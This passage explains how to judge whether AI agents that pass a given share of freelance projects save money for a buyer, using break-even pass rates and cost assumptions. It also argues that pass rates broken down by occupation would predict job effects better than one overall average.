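This buyer would lose money using the agent at a pass rate of either 2.5% or 5%, so that doubling makes no difference. At 41.3%, most attempts still fail, but the agent saves about a quarter of the cost. The buyer can't decide whether to use the agent just from knowing that the rate is multiplying or that most attempts fail, because both are true in both cases.

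The break-even point here is 16.7%, but it depends on the assumed costs. If checking took an expert two hours at $100 an hour, the break-even point would be about 42%. Projects that agents pass may also be cheaper than average, as they were at launch, which would reduce the saving.

An average across fields is also a poor guide to any one occupation. Agents that score 41.3% might pass about 40% of the projects in every category, in which case many freelancers would lose some of their work. Or they might pass nearly all the projects in some categories and almost none in others, in which case a few groups could lose most of their work while others noticed little change. The early passes were concentrated in a few areas, so pass rates by category would be more useful than another overall record for predicting which jobs will change first.
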